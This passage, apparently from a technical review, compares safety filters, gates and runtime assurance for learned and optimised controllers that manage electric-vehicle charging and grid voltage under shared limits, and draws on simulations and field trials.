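The filter reduced violations in every run, and on average at least 99% of cars still left within ten percentage points of their target charge. The benefit of adjusting the authority is less clear. Compared with a fixed authority, an adjusted one left fewer violations on two networks and more on three, and several of these differences are much smaller than the variation between training runs. The average reward was higher with the adjusted authority on all five networks, though negligibly so on one.

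Even the lowest rate, 0.52%, amounts to about 400 house-hours a day outside the voltage band. One reason violations remain is the limited authority. On the smallest network, raising the limit from 0.2 to 0.5 cut violations from 3.81% to 0.01% but increased the average penalty per car from 98 to 152 points. The penalty includes energy costs, battery wear and late charging.

The filter also settles for an approximate solution, because an exact one for thousands of cars would take too long. It goes through the flagged houses ten times, starting with the worst. At each house it makes the smallest change that would fix the voltage there, then trims the change to the authority limit. Some voltages may still be too low after the tenth round.

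The final step applies service rules, which can override the filter. They set the power of absent cars to zero, even if the filter's correction relied on those cars discharging. If a car still needs at least 90% of the maximum energy it could take before leaving, the rules switch it to full power, which can reverse the correction entirely.

Errors in the linear model add to these problems. It predicted the direction of voltage changes well but greatly overstated their size. The scaling factor that best matched its predictions to full power-flow calculations was typically 0.29 on the network with 1,236 cars and 0.46 on the largest, so the simple check's fixed factor of 0.31 cannot suit both. The check also starts from the previous hour's voltage, so it can miss a sudden rise in household load.

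These results do not show that the filter would protect a transformer, because Wang and colleagues set no thermal limits in their controller and multiplied the transformers' capacity by four so that voltage would become a problem first. They also reduced household load to 70% and line impedance to 30% of the original values. Their model assumes that the three phases of the supply are equally loaded, which is often untrue on streets with single-phase chargers.

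### Two very different results without a filter

In another comparison in the same paper, the HetGPS policy without a voltage filter has violation rates of 0.001% to 0.058% across the same five networks, far below its unfiltered rates of 3.93% to 7.74% in the filter test. According to the appendix, the rates differ because the two comparisons used different sets of trained policies. Each had its own three training runs per network, so the filter's reductions are measured from the higher rates.

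Wang and colleagues do not explain why one set of policies caused so many more violations than the other. The first set earned less reward than the unfiltered second set, which suggests that its policies charged more cautiously. But it earned almost as much as the filtered second set. On the largest network, the cautious policies had an average penalty of 108.5 points per car and a violation rate of 0.001%, compared with 107.9 points and 0.52% for the filtered ones. Good training alone thus gave far fewer voltage violations for nearly the same penalty. To rely on training alone, however, an operator would have to know in advance which kind of policy a training run had produced, and the filter gives some protection against a bad one.

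### Other ways to check and replace an action

A power-flow program can replace the linear model if there is time to run it. *Grounded, Compute-Efficient LLM Policy Agents for Energy-Poverty Equity* (Jadhav and More, 2026) simulates a local electricity market on a standard test feeder with 33 connection points. A language model sets price limits and subsidies every six hours, and trained agents trade power and run home batteries within those limits. Each hour, a gate calculates every voltage and line load that the trades would cause. If any is outside its limit, the gate reduces all the trades by the same factor.

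The gate finds the factor by repeated halving. If full power fails, it tries half; if half passes, it tries three quarters, and so on. Ten trials find the factor to within about 0.1%. Because the same factor applies to everyone, one weak spot at the end of a line can reduce power even for houses on a branch with no voltage problem. As described, the factor also applies to each connection point's whole net power, which includes household use that software could not turn down.

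The simulated winter day had no violations with the gate and 55 without it. Those violations came from the trading agents, because the language model did not control any device in either case. Jadhav and More describe the case without the gate as direct control by the language model, but they changed nothing except removing the gate.

*Safely Mitigating Grid Imbalance* (Hussain, Farrokhabadi and Zareipour, 2026) replaces the power-flow calculation with a learned classifier. The simulated feeder has 123 connection points and three soft open points, which are electronic devices that move power between parts of a network. Each device has one policy aimed at good performance and a second, called a recourse policy, that provides a safer alternative. The classifier $C$ scores the three devices' joint action. If the score is positive, the devices carry out that action. Otherwise, all three switch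 to their recourse actions.

The classifier learns from actions that the simulation has carried out. The label $y$ is 1 if all voltages stayed within their limits and −1 otherwise, and the training loss is

$$\max\{0,\ 1-y\,C\}$$

A safe action with a score of 0.4 has a loss of 0.6 even though the classifier judged it correctly, while an unsafe action with the same score has a loss of 1.4. Training therefore pushes the scores of safe and unsafe actions further apart. The replacement actions are the weak point because the gate does not check them before the devices carry them out, although training rewards the recourse policies for high classifier scores. Learned parts can therefore fail at two successive stages. The classifier can miss a dangerous action, and a recourse policy can choose a replacement that is also dangerous.

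On high-voltage transmission grids, many actions are switching operations, which cannot be scaled by a factor. The shield in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* simulates each proposed action one step ahead and rejects it if any line would exceed its limit. It then searches a short list of prepared actions for a safe one that changes as little as possible. In 30 simulated runs of up to 200 steps, a learned policy kept a small grid running for an average of 164 steps without the shield and 188 with it. A controller that picked random safe actions lasted 102 steps. An action can pass a one-step check and still lead to a state from which no safe action remains. Car chargers are less prone to this because they can usually stop at any moment.

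In CommonPower, Eichelbeck and colleagues use a safeguard that looks further ahead, planning over several hours and choosing a first action that lets the battery stay within its limits throughout. It uses ranges instead of single forecasts, so a plan must work for both the highest and the lowest expected household load. One version, projection, picks the safe action closest to the proposed one, and another picks a safe action at random. Each safeguard covers only one customer or one group under joint control, so meeting the shared limits still depends on whether the grid operator's own devices have enough capacity.

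### What each layer guarantees

The guarantees vary as much as the methods, and some do not cover the shared limit at all.

| Layer | What it guarantees | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling to headroom (Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues) | Charging never pushes the transformer above its cap | The layer knows the household load for the coming interval, and cars obey their commands |
| HetGPS filter (Wang and colleagues) | Its correction to each command stays within the authority limit, but voltage may still be wrong | Service rules may change the command afterwards |
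| Power-flow gate (Jadhav and More) | All voltages and line loads stay within limits | The grid model is exact, and a strong enough reduction always solves the problem |
| Classifier with recourse (Hussain and colleagues) | What its designers call "probabilistic soft-guarantees" | The remaining errors of the classifier and the recourse policies are rare |
| One-step shield | No line exceeds its limit in the next step | The simulation is right, and the list of prepared actions contains a safe one |
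| CommonPower safeguard (Eichelbeck and colleagues) | Each customer's devices stay within their own limits | The model covers everything the devices can do, and forecasts stay within their ranges |

The perfect results in these studies come from tests that gave the correcting layer nearly perfect information. The scaling layer received the exact household load, and the gate used a full power-flow calculation of the simulated feeder. Such tests show that the program works as its equations specify. The HetGPS test was harder because the filter used a simplified model, while its results were checked with a full calculation. On the same networks, even a planner given the whole day's data in advance left violations of 1.0% to 1.4%. That planner used a linear voltage model and could exceed the limits at a penalty.

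### Information, infeasible cases and curtailment

Scaling the chargers' requests to fit the headroom requires every request and one figure for the household load behind each transformer. Voltage correction requires far more data. With 3,218 cars, the HetGPS filter stores how each charger affects each of 6,375 points in the network, which is over 20 million numbers. It also requires recent voltage readings from the houses with cars, and few distribution operators have that many sensors. Computing time is a smaller obstacle. The scaling layer takes about half a millisecond for 600 ports, and a HetGPS-style filter with fixed authority added at most 0.4 seconds to each hourly decision. Separate filters at each charger would require less communication, but giving each charger a fixed share of the headroom leaves capacity unused.

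Sometimes no correction is enough. If household load alone exceeds the cap, the scaling layer stops every car and the transformer is still overloaded. If the voltage is too low before any car charges, only discharging batteries or the operator's own equipment can raise it. In such cases an optimisation program may find no solution. The designer has to decide beforehand what the chargers should do when this happens, because a layer that falls back on passing the original proposal through would fail when the grid is under most strain.

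Each correction also determines who gets less power, even if nobody designed it as a sharing rule. The least-squares correction for voltage cuts power most for drivers at the end of the line, whose cars affect voltage most. Proportional scaling treats equal requests equally, but it rewards exaggeration. If two cars share 11 kW and each requests 5.5 kW, both get what they asked for. If one requests 11 kW, it gets 7.3 kW and the other gets 3.7 kW. Separate learners that train behind such a layer could learn to always request the maximum. The layer would still protect the transformer, but the requests would no longer show which car needs power most.

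### Policies that rely on the filter

Using a filter during training can also weaken the policy. If the headroom is 22 kW and the filter scales a 44 kW request down to 22 kW, the policy earns the same reward as if it had requested 22 kW, so it doesn't learn to request less. The usual remedy is to penalize the policy for each correction.

Eichelbeck and colleagues tested this in a simulation of one household with solar panels and a battery. They trained each type of policy five times and ran it for five separate weeks with perfect forecasts and a safeguard in place. An optimal controller would have paid €18.55 for electricity over the five weeks.

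| Safeguard during training | Penalty | Cost over five weeks (€) | Corrections per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 24.58 | 2.44 |
| None | Fixed | 22.78 | 2.96 |
| Projection | None | 24.50 | 2.32 |
| Projection | Fixed | 26.96 | 0.08 |
| Random safe action | None | 27.05 | 0.40 |
| Random safe action | Fixed | 26.57 | 0.12 |

The fixed penalty almost eliminated corrections for policies trained with projection, but their electricity cost 10% more. Eichelbeck and colleagues suggest that these policies avoided the top and bottom of the battery's range. The test is weak evidence that training behind a filter makes a policy dependent on it, because without a penalty, policies trained with projection were corrected about as often as those trained with no safeguard. The test also had no shared limit, and corrections were rare even in the worst case, at about three in 168 hours.

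Wang et al. and Sajedi-Hosseini et al. avoid the problem by training without the filter and adding it afterwards. The policy then cannot learn to rely on corrections, but its training also doesn't prepare it for them. In one HetGPS test, a policy trained with 1,236 cars ran on the network with 3,218 cars, where its violation rate was 5.2% without the filter and 0.57% with it. After 25 simulated days of extra training on the larger network, the rate without the filter was almost unchanged at 5.4%, but the rate with the filter had risen to 2.0%, an increase that testing the policy without the filter would not have revealed.

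## Tests with wrong measurements and wrong grid models

If a safety filter's measurements or grid model are wrong, it can allow an overload even when it works as designed. A learned policy has the same weakness because it chooses its actions from the same kind of data. Most simulations supply correct data to both, so tests with deliberate errors are a better guide to how they would perform on a real feeder.

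### Late and misread charger data

Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues corrupted the data that their trained TC-CPL policies received at the 42 kW transformer. The scaling layer was off, so nothing corrected the policies' commands. The table covers five policies on the same 100 simulated days. The last column gives the average of the five policies' worst intervals.

| Error in the policy's data | Overloaded days (%) | Overload (kWh/day) | Worst excess (kW) |
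|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| Port data 15 minutes late | 22.6 | 0.164 | 7.2 |
| Port shown as empty, 10% of readings | 13.8 | 0.150 | 9.6 |
| "Charging" and "full" swapped, 10% of readings | 13.4 | 0.112 | 8.5 |
| Household load 15 minutes late | 6.4 | 0.020 | 3.4 |
| Household load read 20% low | 4.4 | 0.012 | 1.7 |
| Transformer rating read 5% high | 1.2 | 0.004 | 1.0 |

Errors about the ports do the most harm because TC-CPL corrects Round-Robin's commands only at ports that appear to be charging. If a charging port appears empty or full, Round-Robin's command goes through uncorrected. Round-Robin ignores the transformer's limit, and one such command can be 11 kW, a quarter of the cap. With late data, every newly arrived car looks like an empty port for one interval, which probably explains why this error affected the most days.

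An error in the household load usually matters less. The policies trained with 2.1 kW (5%) less transformer capacity. This margin covers a 20% underestimate of household load as long as households use no more than 10.5 kW. Even with late port data, the daily overload was less than a tenth of Round-Robin's.

By contrast, too low a figure for household load can make the scaling layer cause an overload, but a misread port cannot.

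The tests were also somewhat lenient because Round-Robin still received the correct port data, although on a real site it would probably use the same faulty readings as the policy.

### Errors in the grid's records

A wrong entry in the grid's records stays until someone corrects it, whereas a bad reading may be gone 15 minutes later. Such entries are common on real grids. Orion (2024), a New Zealand distribution company, lists about 40% of its low-voltage overhead line types as unknown. Many homes connect to only one of the three live wires, or phases, of a three-phase supply, and Orion has checked in the field which phase is used for only 20% of its customers. According to EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, wrong phase records most often concern customers and the small transformers that serve them.

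*From Imperfect Signals to Trustworthy Structure (2025)* describes real utility data in which some meters are assigned to the wrong transformer. This is a serious error for a shared cap. If the records place ten homes behind the neighbouring transformer, the calculated headroom is too high at one transformer and too low at the other. Operating envelopes have a similar weakness because grid companies calculate them from forecasts of customers' power and of the voltage at the start of the feeder, as AEMO's *Determining the Impact of Update Frequency on Operating Envelope Efficacy* (2023) points out.

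*Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Congestion Management in Low-Voltage Grids* (Hoppe, Bouchkati and colleagues, 2026) compares measurement errors with grid-model errors. It uses the layout of a real German grid but simulates the loads and the controller's actions. A classifier detects whether any line or voltage is outside its limits, and a learned policy then reduces solar output, car charging or heat pump use. Both receive measurements from only 10% of the connection points.

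The controller reduced the total size of the violations by 98.9% with correct data and by 98.8% with realistic measurement noise. Hoppe and colleagues then trained a controller on a grid model with a random error in each line's electrical properties, typically about 5%, and tested it on the correct grid. This controller reduced violations by 79.6%, and the classifier missed 9.2% of violations, up from 0.3%. The model's errors seem to have made voltages look higher than they were, so the controller cut too little power. A different set of random errors might have made it cut too much.

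Grid operators can estimate missing voltages from the measurements they have, but the estimates are often too rough for this purpose. *Coupling Scenario-Based Grid Simulations with State Estimation (2026)* reports voltage errors of 2.6 to 3.6% in a simulated rural network with poor metering equipment, even when power is measured at the transformer. An operator could recognise a voltage below 90% of nominal but might miss one slightly below the 95% limit. *Hard-Constrained Probabilistic Factor Graph Neural Network for Distribution System State Estimation (2026)* reports that wrong phase records degrade such estimates more than wrong line impedances do.

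### A gate with an optimistic model

*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) measures how often a gate approves unsafe actions when its model is wrong. The gate uses a grid twin, a computer model of the network, to calculate the power flows each proposed action would cause. It blocks any action that would overload a line, cut off part of the grid, or exceed a limit on generators or on disconnected load. The simulated grid is a small transmission network with 14 connection points.

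In 500 trials, a program proposed 421 unsafe actions, and the gate released none of them. However, Rafy used the gate's own model to determine which actions were unsafe, so the result confirms only that the gate applies its rule correctly.

In a separate test, the real grid differed from the model. The table gives the percentage of unsafe actions that the gate approved.

| Size of the error | Random errors in measured loads | All line ratings lower than in the model |
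|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.9 | 10.2 |
| 10% | 4.0 | 16.9 |
| 20% | 5.6 | 30.1 |

Random load errors partly cancel out, as the choices of independent chargers do, but rating errors in the same direction on every line do not. If the model allows 100 MW on a line that can carry only 80, the gate approves flows between 80 and 100 MW. Lowering the ratings in the model by 20% would prevent this, but it would also block safe actions wherever the original ratings were right. The 30% figure depends on ratings that Rafy invented for the test, so it does not predict how often a gate on a feeder would fail.

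### When the controller and the gate share an error

A policy and the separate gate that approves its actions can agree on an unsafe action if both rely on the same faulty measurement, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Suppose households behind the 42 kW transformer use 30 kW, but a faulty meter reports 20 kW. The policy requests 22 kW for charging, the gate calculates 22 kW of headroom and approves the request, and the transformer carries 52 kW. A better policy or a stricter calculation would not help, because both would start from the same wrong number. Xia (2026) calls this a shared-evidence failure in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*.

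Xia proposes a gate that collects some evidence of its own. It is designed for solar systems that ask to export more power, which raises the voltage nearby. After the usual check with a grid model, the gate reads customers' meters at the four points where the model predicts the largest rise. At each point $j$, it adds the predicted rise $\Delta\hat v_j$ to the measured voltage $y_j$ and requires

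$$y_j+\Delta\hat v_j\le V_{\max}$$

Suppose the limit is 105% of nominal, the estimated voltage is 103% and the predicted rise is 1.5 percentage points. The usual check predicts 104.5% and approves the request. If the customer's meter reads 104%, the new check predicts 105.5% and refuses it.

The predicted rise still comes from the grid's records, so the gate also tests it with a trial step. It allows a half or a quarter of the request and compares the actual change in voltage with the prediction. In the example, suppose the meter reads 103% but the full request would raise the voltage by 2.5 points, to 105.5%. A half step then raises it by 1.25 points instead of the predicted 0.75. That half-point difference is about 3.5 times the typical random error in comparing two readings, so the gate can detect it. With a quarter step, the difference is only 1.8 times the typical error and could be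 mistaken for noise.

Xia tested the gate on a simulated feeder with 123 connection points and 26 solar systems, using 1,654 requests that would bring the highest voltage close to the limit. One model represented the real grid, and a second represented the operator's records, some with errors. The first four rows of the table give the percentage of unsafe requests that each gate approved.

| Error in the records | Usual gate | Usual gate with a 0.5% margin | Gate with meter readings and trial step |
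|---|---|---|---|
| Solar system listed on the wrong phase | 42 | 13 | 12 |
| Line impedance 60% higher than recorded | 24 | 0 | 10 |
| Inverter's voltage control off but listed as on | 12 | 0 | 3 |
| Voltage regulator's setting reported one step low | 14 | 0 | 1 |
| *Safe requests refused when the records are correct* | 3 | 51 | 22 |

Against these accidental errors, a simple margin let through about as many unsafe requests as the new gate, or fewer, but it refused half of the safe requests, compared with 22% for the new gate. These refusal rates come from a deliberately hard test in which every safe request would have ended within 1% of the limit. Further from the limit, the check with meter readings almost never refuses a request. More accurate meters would also reduce refusals. In a version without the trial step, reducing the meters' constant error from 0.5% to 0.1% lowered refusals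 from 36% to 9%.

The independent readings had a clearer advantage when someone deliberately falsified the solar systems' data, because they stopped most of the unsafe requests that the usual gate approved.

Wrong phase records remain the hardest problem because the meters' phase labels come from the same records, so an accurate reading can describe a different wire from the one the gate is checking. In these cases the gate often had room for only a quarter step, which was too small to expose the error clearly. Larger record errors, such as a switch listed in the wrong position, were easier to catch. The usual tests for inconsistent data prevented every unsafe approval, but they also blocked all safe requests until someone corrected the record.

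Xia also offered the new gate as an optional tool to two Claude language models that handled the requests. The models used it in at least 93% of runs. Making it compulsory did not reduce violations, because almost all violations came from requests the gate had approved.

For a transformer's cap, a power meter on the transformer could provide the separate reading. It would need its own connection to the gate and could not be the meter used for the headroom figure. In the example with the faulty household meter, the transformer meter would show 30 kW before any car started charging. Readings from customers' meters take minutes to arrive, so Xia suggests reserving these checks for requests near the limit.

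### When a new policy changes the conditions

Some gates rely on an error rate that engineers measured under the existing controller. A new policy can move the grid into different conditions, where the old error rate no longer applies. The HetGPS voltage filter, for example, left more violations after its policy was trained further.

*Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) addresses this problem for transmission grids. Operators check whether the loss of any single line would overload another. A full calculation for every possible outage takes too long to repeat constantly, so they use a fast approximation to skip outages that look harmless. If the approximation is poor under the new controller, they may skip dangerous ones.

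The remedy is to keep checking a random sample. At each operating point, a program gives every outage a risk score and runs the full calculation on a few chosen at random. From these results, it sets a score below which it can skip the remaining outages, and it checks everything above that score in full. The sample has to be large enough to justify skipping anything. If more than a share $\alpha$ of the skipped outages were dangerous, the chance that $n$ sampled ones would all be harmless is at most

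$$(1-\alpha)^n$$

This falls below 10% at 15 samples for $\alpha=15\%$ and at 45 samples for $\alpha=5\%$. Because the samples come from the grid's current state, the guarantee does not depend on how the controller was designed or how good the approximation is; a poor approximation only increases the number of full calculations.

Manoharan tested this on a simulated grid with 300 connection points, replacing a conventional dispatch rule with an optimiser that minimises cost and ignores outages. The share of outages that would overload a line rose from 30% to 61%. With the threshold calibrated under the old rule, 16.6% of the skipped outages were dangerous, slightly above the allowed 15%. Sampling reduced this to 4.3%, but the program had to run 84% of the full calculations instead of 54%.

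In other tests, where only the load changed, the method saved 29 to 75% of the calculations. The old threshold could also fail much more badly in these tests. On a grid with 1,354 connection points, 67% of the outages it skipped were dangerous, compared with 1.1% of those skipped using sampling.

None of these tests used a learned controller. Sampling would not reveal a wrong line rating, because even the full calculation assumes that the grid model is right. For a single transformer, sampling would save no computation, because a single sum checks the whole fleet. It might help with voltage on a large feeder, where each check needs a power-flow calculation. But an allowed error rate of 15% would be far too high for actions, which take effect immediately, whereas outages may never happen.

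### Retraining a policy behind the same gate

An operator may want to retrain a policy whenever tariffs, cars or the site change, but repeating the whole safety argument each time would take a lot of work. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, the argument can depend only on the gate and therefore hold for any policy.

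The gate has to ensure that everything it would permit is safe, which is stricter than having a low error rate for each proposal. Suppose a gate wrongly approves 5% of unsafe proposals, and the policy keeps submitting new ones until one passes. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ unsafe proposals passes is

$$1-(1-0.05)^k$$

This probability is 40% for ten attempts and 92% for fifty. Repeated attempts don't require a malicious policy, since many planning programs routinely retry after a refusal.

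The policy must also reach the chargers only through the gate, and the gate must not relax its checks when the policy reports high confidence. When the gate permits nothing, the chargers need a fallback that engineers have separately shown to be safe.

Finally, the estimate of the grid's state has to remain valid whatever the policy does. A program that learned to estimate household load while cars charged only at night might mistake charging for household use after a retrained policy moved it to midday. If all these conditions hold, then for every policy

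$$\mathbb{P}(\text{violation})\ \le\ \Gamma+\sum_t\varepsilon_t+\eta$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the chance that the grid's true state is ever outside the estimated range. The term $\varepsilon_t$ is the chance that the gate's calculation at step $t$ permits an action that would be unsafe somewhere in that range, and $\eta$ is the remaining risk in the fallback and the rest of the design. A fixed calculation, such as scaling to the headroom, can make every $\varepsilon_t$ zero.

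Suppose an estimate puts household load between 18 and 24 kW. A scaling layer for the 42 kW transformer should use the higher figure and allow 18 kW of charging. If such ranges contain the true load throughout the day with 99% probability, and the equipment always follows its commands, the chance of an overload that day is at most 1%. This 1% bound still holds if the policy is retrained, though retraining can change how well the site uses its spare capacity.

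The ranges have to be right for every part of the grid at once. If an operator has separate 95% ranges for 13 transformers and their errors are independent, all 13 are right only 51% of the time.

Wan and colleagues also prove that a gate cannot make up for missing information. Suppose a request is safe if the phase records are right and unsafe if they are wrong, and no available measurement can distinguish the two cases. A gate that approves the request 90% of the time when it is safe must also approve it 90% of the time when it is unsafe. The operator can add a measurement that distinguishes the cases, permit only actions that are safe in both, or use the fallback.

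The proof covers a single gate that controls every action. With several gates, what one gate can infer about the grid may depend on which actions the others will permit. If two aggregators on the same feeder run separate gates that do not account for each other's commands, both can commit the same headroom unless each has a fixed share of the cap.

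## Field experience with shared limits

Charging companies and utilities already run fleets behind shared limits, mostly with written rules or optimisation programs that recalculate the best schedule from a model. Few use a learned policy. This experience still matters for learned controllers, which would have to work with the same cars, drivers, meters and communication links.

### When a cheap tariff begins

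US drivers on tariffs with cheap and expensive hours generally set their cars to start charging soon after the expensive hours end, according to Brattle's *Demonstrating the Full Value of Managed Electric Vehicle Charging* (2026). In *Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition*, Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of this timing in a randomised experiment with 202 electric cars in Alberta, Canada, in the second half of 2023.

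The owners of 70 cars earned 3.5 Canadian cents for every kilowatt-hour they charged at home between 10 pm and 6 am or between 10 am and 2 pm, which made electricity about 19% cheaper in those hours. The owners of another 70 cars earned the same reward at any hour but let an app schedule their charging. Drivers entered a departure time and a target charge, and an algorithm made the cars in each group take turns. Bailey and colleagues describe this as sequencing and mention no learned policy. The owners of the other 62 cars received no incentive.

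Electric cars are still too sparse in Alberta to overload many real transformers, so the researchers put the cars into groups of ten and treated each group as if it shared one transformer. Every day they assigned each group a random capacity between 12 and 24 kW and subtracted the typical load of ten homes. That left room for one to three cars to charge at once. The table gives the average overload per hour before the experiment and the estimated change relative to the cars without an incentive.

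| Group | Hours | Overload before (kWh per hour) | Change (kWh per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap-hours reward | Peak | 1.10 | −0.77 |
| Cheap-hours reward | Off-peak | 0.72 | +0.96 |
| Managed charging | Peak | 1.09 | −0.72 |
| Managed charging | Off-peak | 0.74 | −0.15 (not significant) |

The cheap-hours reward cut overload by 70% in peak hours but raised it by 133% in off-peak hours. Each period covers twelve hours a day, so the total rose by only about 10%. *The overlooked price feedback* (2026), a review of research on price-responsive devices, reports that total overload more than doubled, but these averages do not support that. The harm came mainly from concentrating load. The highest load on a ten-car transformer averaged 24% higher with the reward than without any incentive.

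Managed charging reduced total overload by about 47% and the highest load by 17%, although it hardly changed how much the average car charged in peak and off-peak hours. Bailey and colleagues explain the difference with a rule from 1964 for sizing a transformer:

$$q_T=\sum_i\big(\bar q_i+\lambda K_i\sigma_i\big)$$

Here $q_T$ is the capacity the transformer needs, $\bar q_i$ is customer $i$'s average demand at peak times and $\sigma_i$ is how much that demand varies. $K_i$ measures how closely the customer's variations coincide with the group's, and $\lambda$ sets the safety margin. A cheap tariff raises $K_i$ because it gives everyone the same starting time, while taking turns lowers it.

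Managed charging removed only about half of the original overload. The algorithm was designed to stay within the capacity, but it allowed an overload when drivers could not otherwise get their charge before departure. An operator protecting a fuse would have to reverse this priority and enforce the cap even if some drivers left without their full charge.

Drivers overrode the algorithm in only 44 of 5,743 home charging sessions. However, 20 cars left the managed group during the experiment, compared with nine in the reward group and three in the group without an incentive. Nine of the 20 were Teslas that lost contact with the app after password errors, and their owners did not complete the required password resets in two systems. On a real transformer, such cars could go back to charging as soon as they were plugged in, leaving less capacity for the algorithm to allocate to the others. When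 Bailey and colleagues assumed that every car that left behaved like one without an incentive, the estimated reduction in peak overload fell only from 0.72 to 0.62 kWh per hour.

The study assigned real cars and drivers to hypothetical transformers. The ten cars assigned to each transformer did not belong to neighbours, and their household load was one typical profile multiplied by ten. Neighbours may commute at similar times, so their charging could coincide more. Bailey and colleagues tested this by putting similar cars together within the two groups that the app only monitored. Overloads became more frequent in both groups, but the reward's additional effect stayed about the same.

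Two other sources agree, though they rely more on simulation. *Achieving Reliable Coordination of Residential Plug-in Electric Vehicle Charging* (2021) describes a home-charging pilot called OptimizEV. Its researchers used real charging sessions to calculate that, if each car had waited for a cheap tariff at midnight, the peak would have been well above that of unmanaged charging on several days in one week. *Smart charging without rebound peaks* summarises a simulation in which every home has an electric car and starts charging when cheap hours begin. This overloads 34 of 56 transformers, compared with five under a flat tariff, and staggering the start times avoids the overloads.

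The share of drivers who respond also matters. The same review summarises a simulation of a South Australian feeder in which 80% of customers have electric cars but only a quarter of all customers use the cheap-hours tariff. On the peak day, the load on the busiest transformer falls from 133% to 125% of its rating. On average days and days with high solar exports, the spike at the start of the cheap hours still raises the maximum load.

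Brinkel and colleagues tested an optimised controller on five real low-voltage grids in Utrecht, the Netherlands. *The overlooked price feedback* summarises their 2023 study, in which the operator of public charging stations scheduled cars using day-ahead prices plus a network charge that depended on the transformer's load. The network charge had three levels, and the operator limited how much power could be drawn at the cheaper ones so that cars would not all move to the same later hour. The transformers were congested 1.3% of the time, compared with 1.6% under uncontrolled charging. Over a year, that would be about 114 hours instead of 140. The gain is modest, but it concerns real transformers, unlike the Canadian result.

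### A random delay of ten minutes

British law requires smart chargers to start at slightly different times. Under *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* (2021), a charger must by default wait a random time of up to 600 seconds before it starts charging or changes its power. It draws a new delay each time, to the nearest second. The charger must also support delays of up to 1,800 seconds and allow the maximum to be changed remotely.

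The delay addresses a problem that the rules' default charging hours could create. According to *Smart EV charging regulations requirements*, a summary from BSI, Britain's standards body, chargers must come with default hours that avoid weekday peaks from 8 to 11 am and from 4 to 10 pm. Many cars plugged in during the evening could therefore start charging at exactly 10 pm. If a million 7 kW chargers did so, national demand would jump by 7,000 MW at once. Random delays of up to ten minutes would slow the rise to about 12 MW a second, giving power stations and batteries time to respond.

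On a single street, the delay does little to protect the transformer. Suppose twenty cars each need two hours at 7 kW. By 10:10 pm all of them are charging, and together they draw 140 kW for at least 110 minutes. With a half-hour delay, the longest the regulations require chargers to support, all twenty would still charge at once for at least 90 minutes. Either period is long enough to heat a transformer or melt a fuse.

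The start times would have to spread over five hours to bring the average down to eight cars, or 56 kW. Even then, more than eight cars would often be charging at once, because independent random starts keep a fleet within a limit only on average. Giving each car a scheduled turn avoids this but requires someone to assign the turns.

The delay can interfere with a cap because it also applies when a charger is about to reduce its power. If an operator told twenty chargers to stop because of an overload, about ten would still be charging five minutes later. The regulations exempt chargers that are providing "response services" and commands that already include an equivalent random delay. The owner can also cancel the delay. An aggregator that relies on chargers to protect a transformer has to make sure that one of these exceptions applies to its stop commands.

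### Who sets the limit and who obeys it

Four arrangements in use today divide the work in different ways. Caltech, in California, shares the capacity of a car park's transformer among the chargers there. In South Australia, the distribution company gives solar homes a changing limit on exports. German distribution companies can turn down large flexible devices when a local grid is overloaded. In Massachusetts, the utilities National Grid and Eversource pay customers to reduce their load when particular substations are under strain. The limits come from optimisation, network calculations and the utilities' decisions about when to act, not from a learned policy.

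| Arrangement | Who sets the limit, and when | Who carries it out | If contact fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech car park | Scheduling program, whenever a car comes or goes and about every five minutes | Charger and car, with circuit breakers as a last resort | On-site computer continues without the internet |
| South Australian exports | Distribution company, for each five-minute interval | Customer's solar inverter | Exports fall to a low fixed limit |
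| German dimming | Distribution company, when it detects an overload | Charger, heat pump, battery or home energy manager | Device can fall back to a preset limit |
| Massachusetts events | Utility, on chosen days | Enrolled devices, unless the customer opts out | That device may provide no reduction |

### The Caltech car park

*Adaptive Charging Networks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2020) describes a garage where 54 chargers of 6.7 kW each share a transformer rated at 150 kVA. Together the chargers could draw 362 kW, 2.4 times the rating. *Large-Scale Adaptive Electric Vehicle Charging* (Lee, Chang and colleagues) warns that uncontrolled charging could trip the circuit breakers.

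The controller uses model predictive control, an optimisation method. Drivers use an app to enter how much energy they need and when they expect to leave. The controller makes a new plan whenever a car arrives or leaves, a request changes, or the utility sends a signal. If none of these happens, it makes a new plan after about five minutes, because cars often charge more slowly than planned.

The plan must respect a limit on every line, transformer and breaker $l$:

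$$\Big|\sum_i A_{li}\,r_i\,e^{j\phi_i}+L_l\Big|\le c_l$$

Here $r_i$ is the current of car $i$, $A_{li}$ describes how much of it flows through $l$, $L_l$ is the current of other equipment and $c_l$ is the limit. The factor $e^{j\phi_i}$ gives the timing of the alternating current. The garage has a three-phase supply, so the currents peak at different moments and add as vectors.

A safety filter that checks only total kilowatts can miss an overload at a site like this one, even with a perfect meter. Each charger connects to two of the three lines, and 26 of the 54 connect to the same pair. Sixteen of those 26 sit in two groups of eight, and each group has a supply line limited to 80 amps. If all 26 are busy and every other space is empty, ten chargers draw 32 amps each and the two groups draw 80 amps each, for a total of 480 amps, or about 100 kW. That is well below the transformer's total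 rating, but each of the two lines may carry only about 420 amps. Limiting the plain sum of all the chargers' currents would prevent this overload, but could leave up to 42% of the capacity unused.

The hardware makes a cap much easier to enforce because the charger sends the car a maximum current, which the car may not exceed. If these maximums fit within every limit, the actual currents do too. *Research Tools for Smart Electric Vehicle Charging* (Lee, Sharma and Low, 2021) makes the same point, and the scaling layer that Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues simulated also relies on it.

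Using all the available capacity is harder. The charging standard allows no current between zero and 6 amps, and some chargers offer only five settings, such as 0, 8, 16, 24 and 32 amps. The program therefore rounds each planned rate down, which could waste up to 10 kW on a site with 50 chargers even with steps of one amp. To reduce this waste, it gives the spare capacity to the cars that lost most from rounding, as long as the limits still hold. A nearly full battery also accepts less than its allotted current. The program lowers that car's maximum to just above what it draws, and raises it again if the car reaches that maximum.

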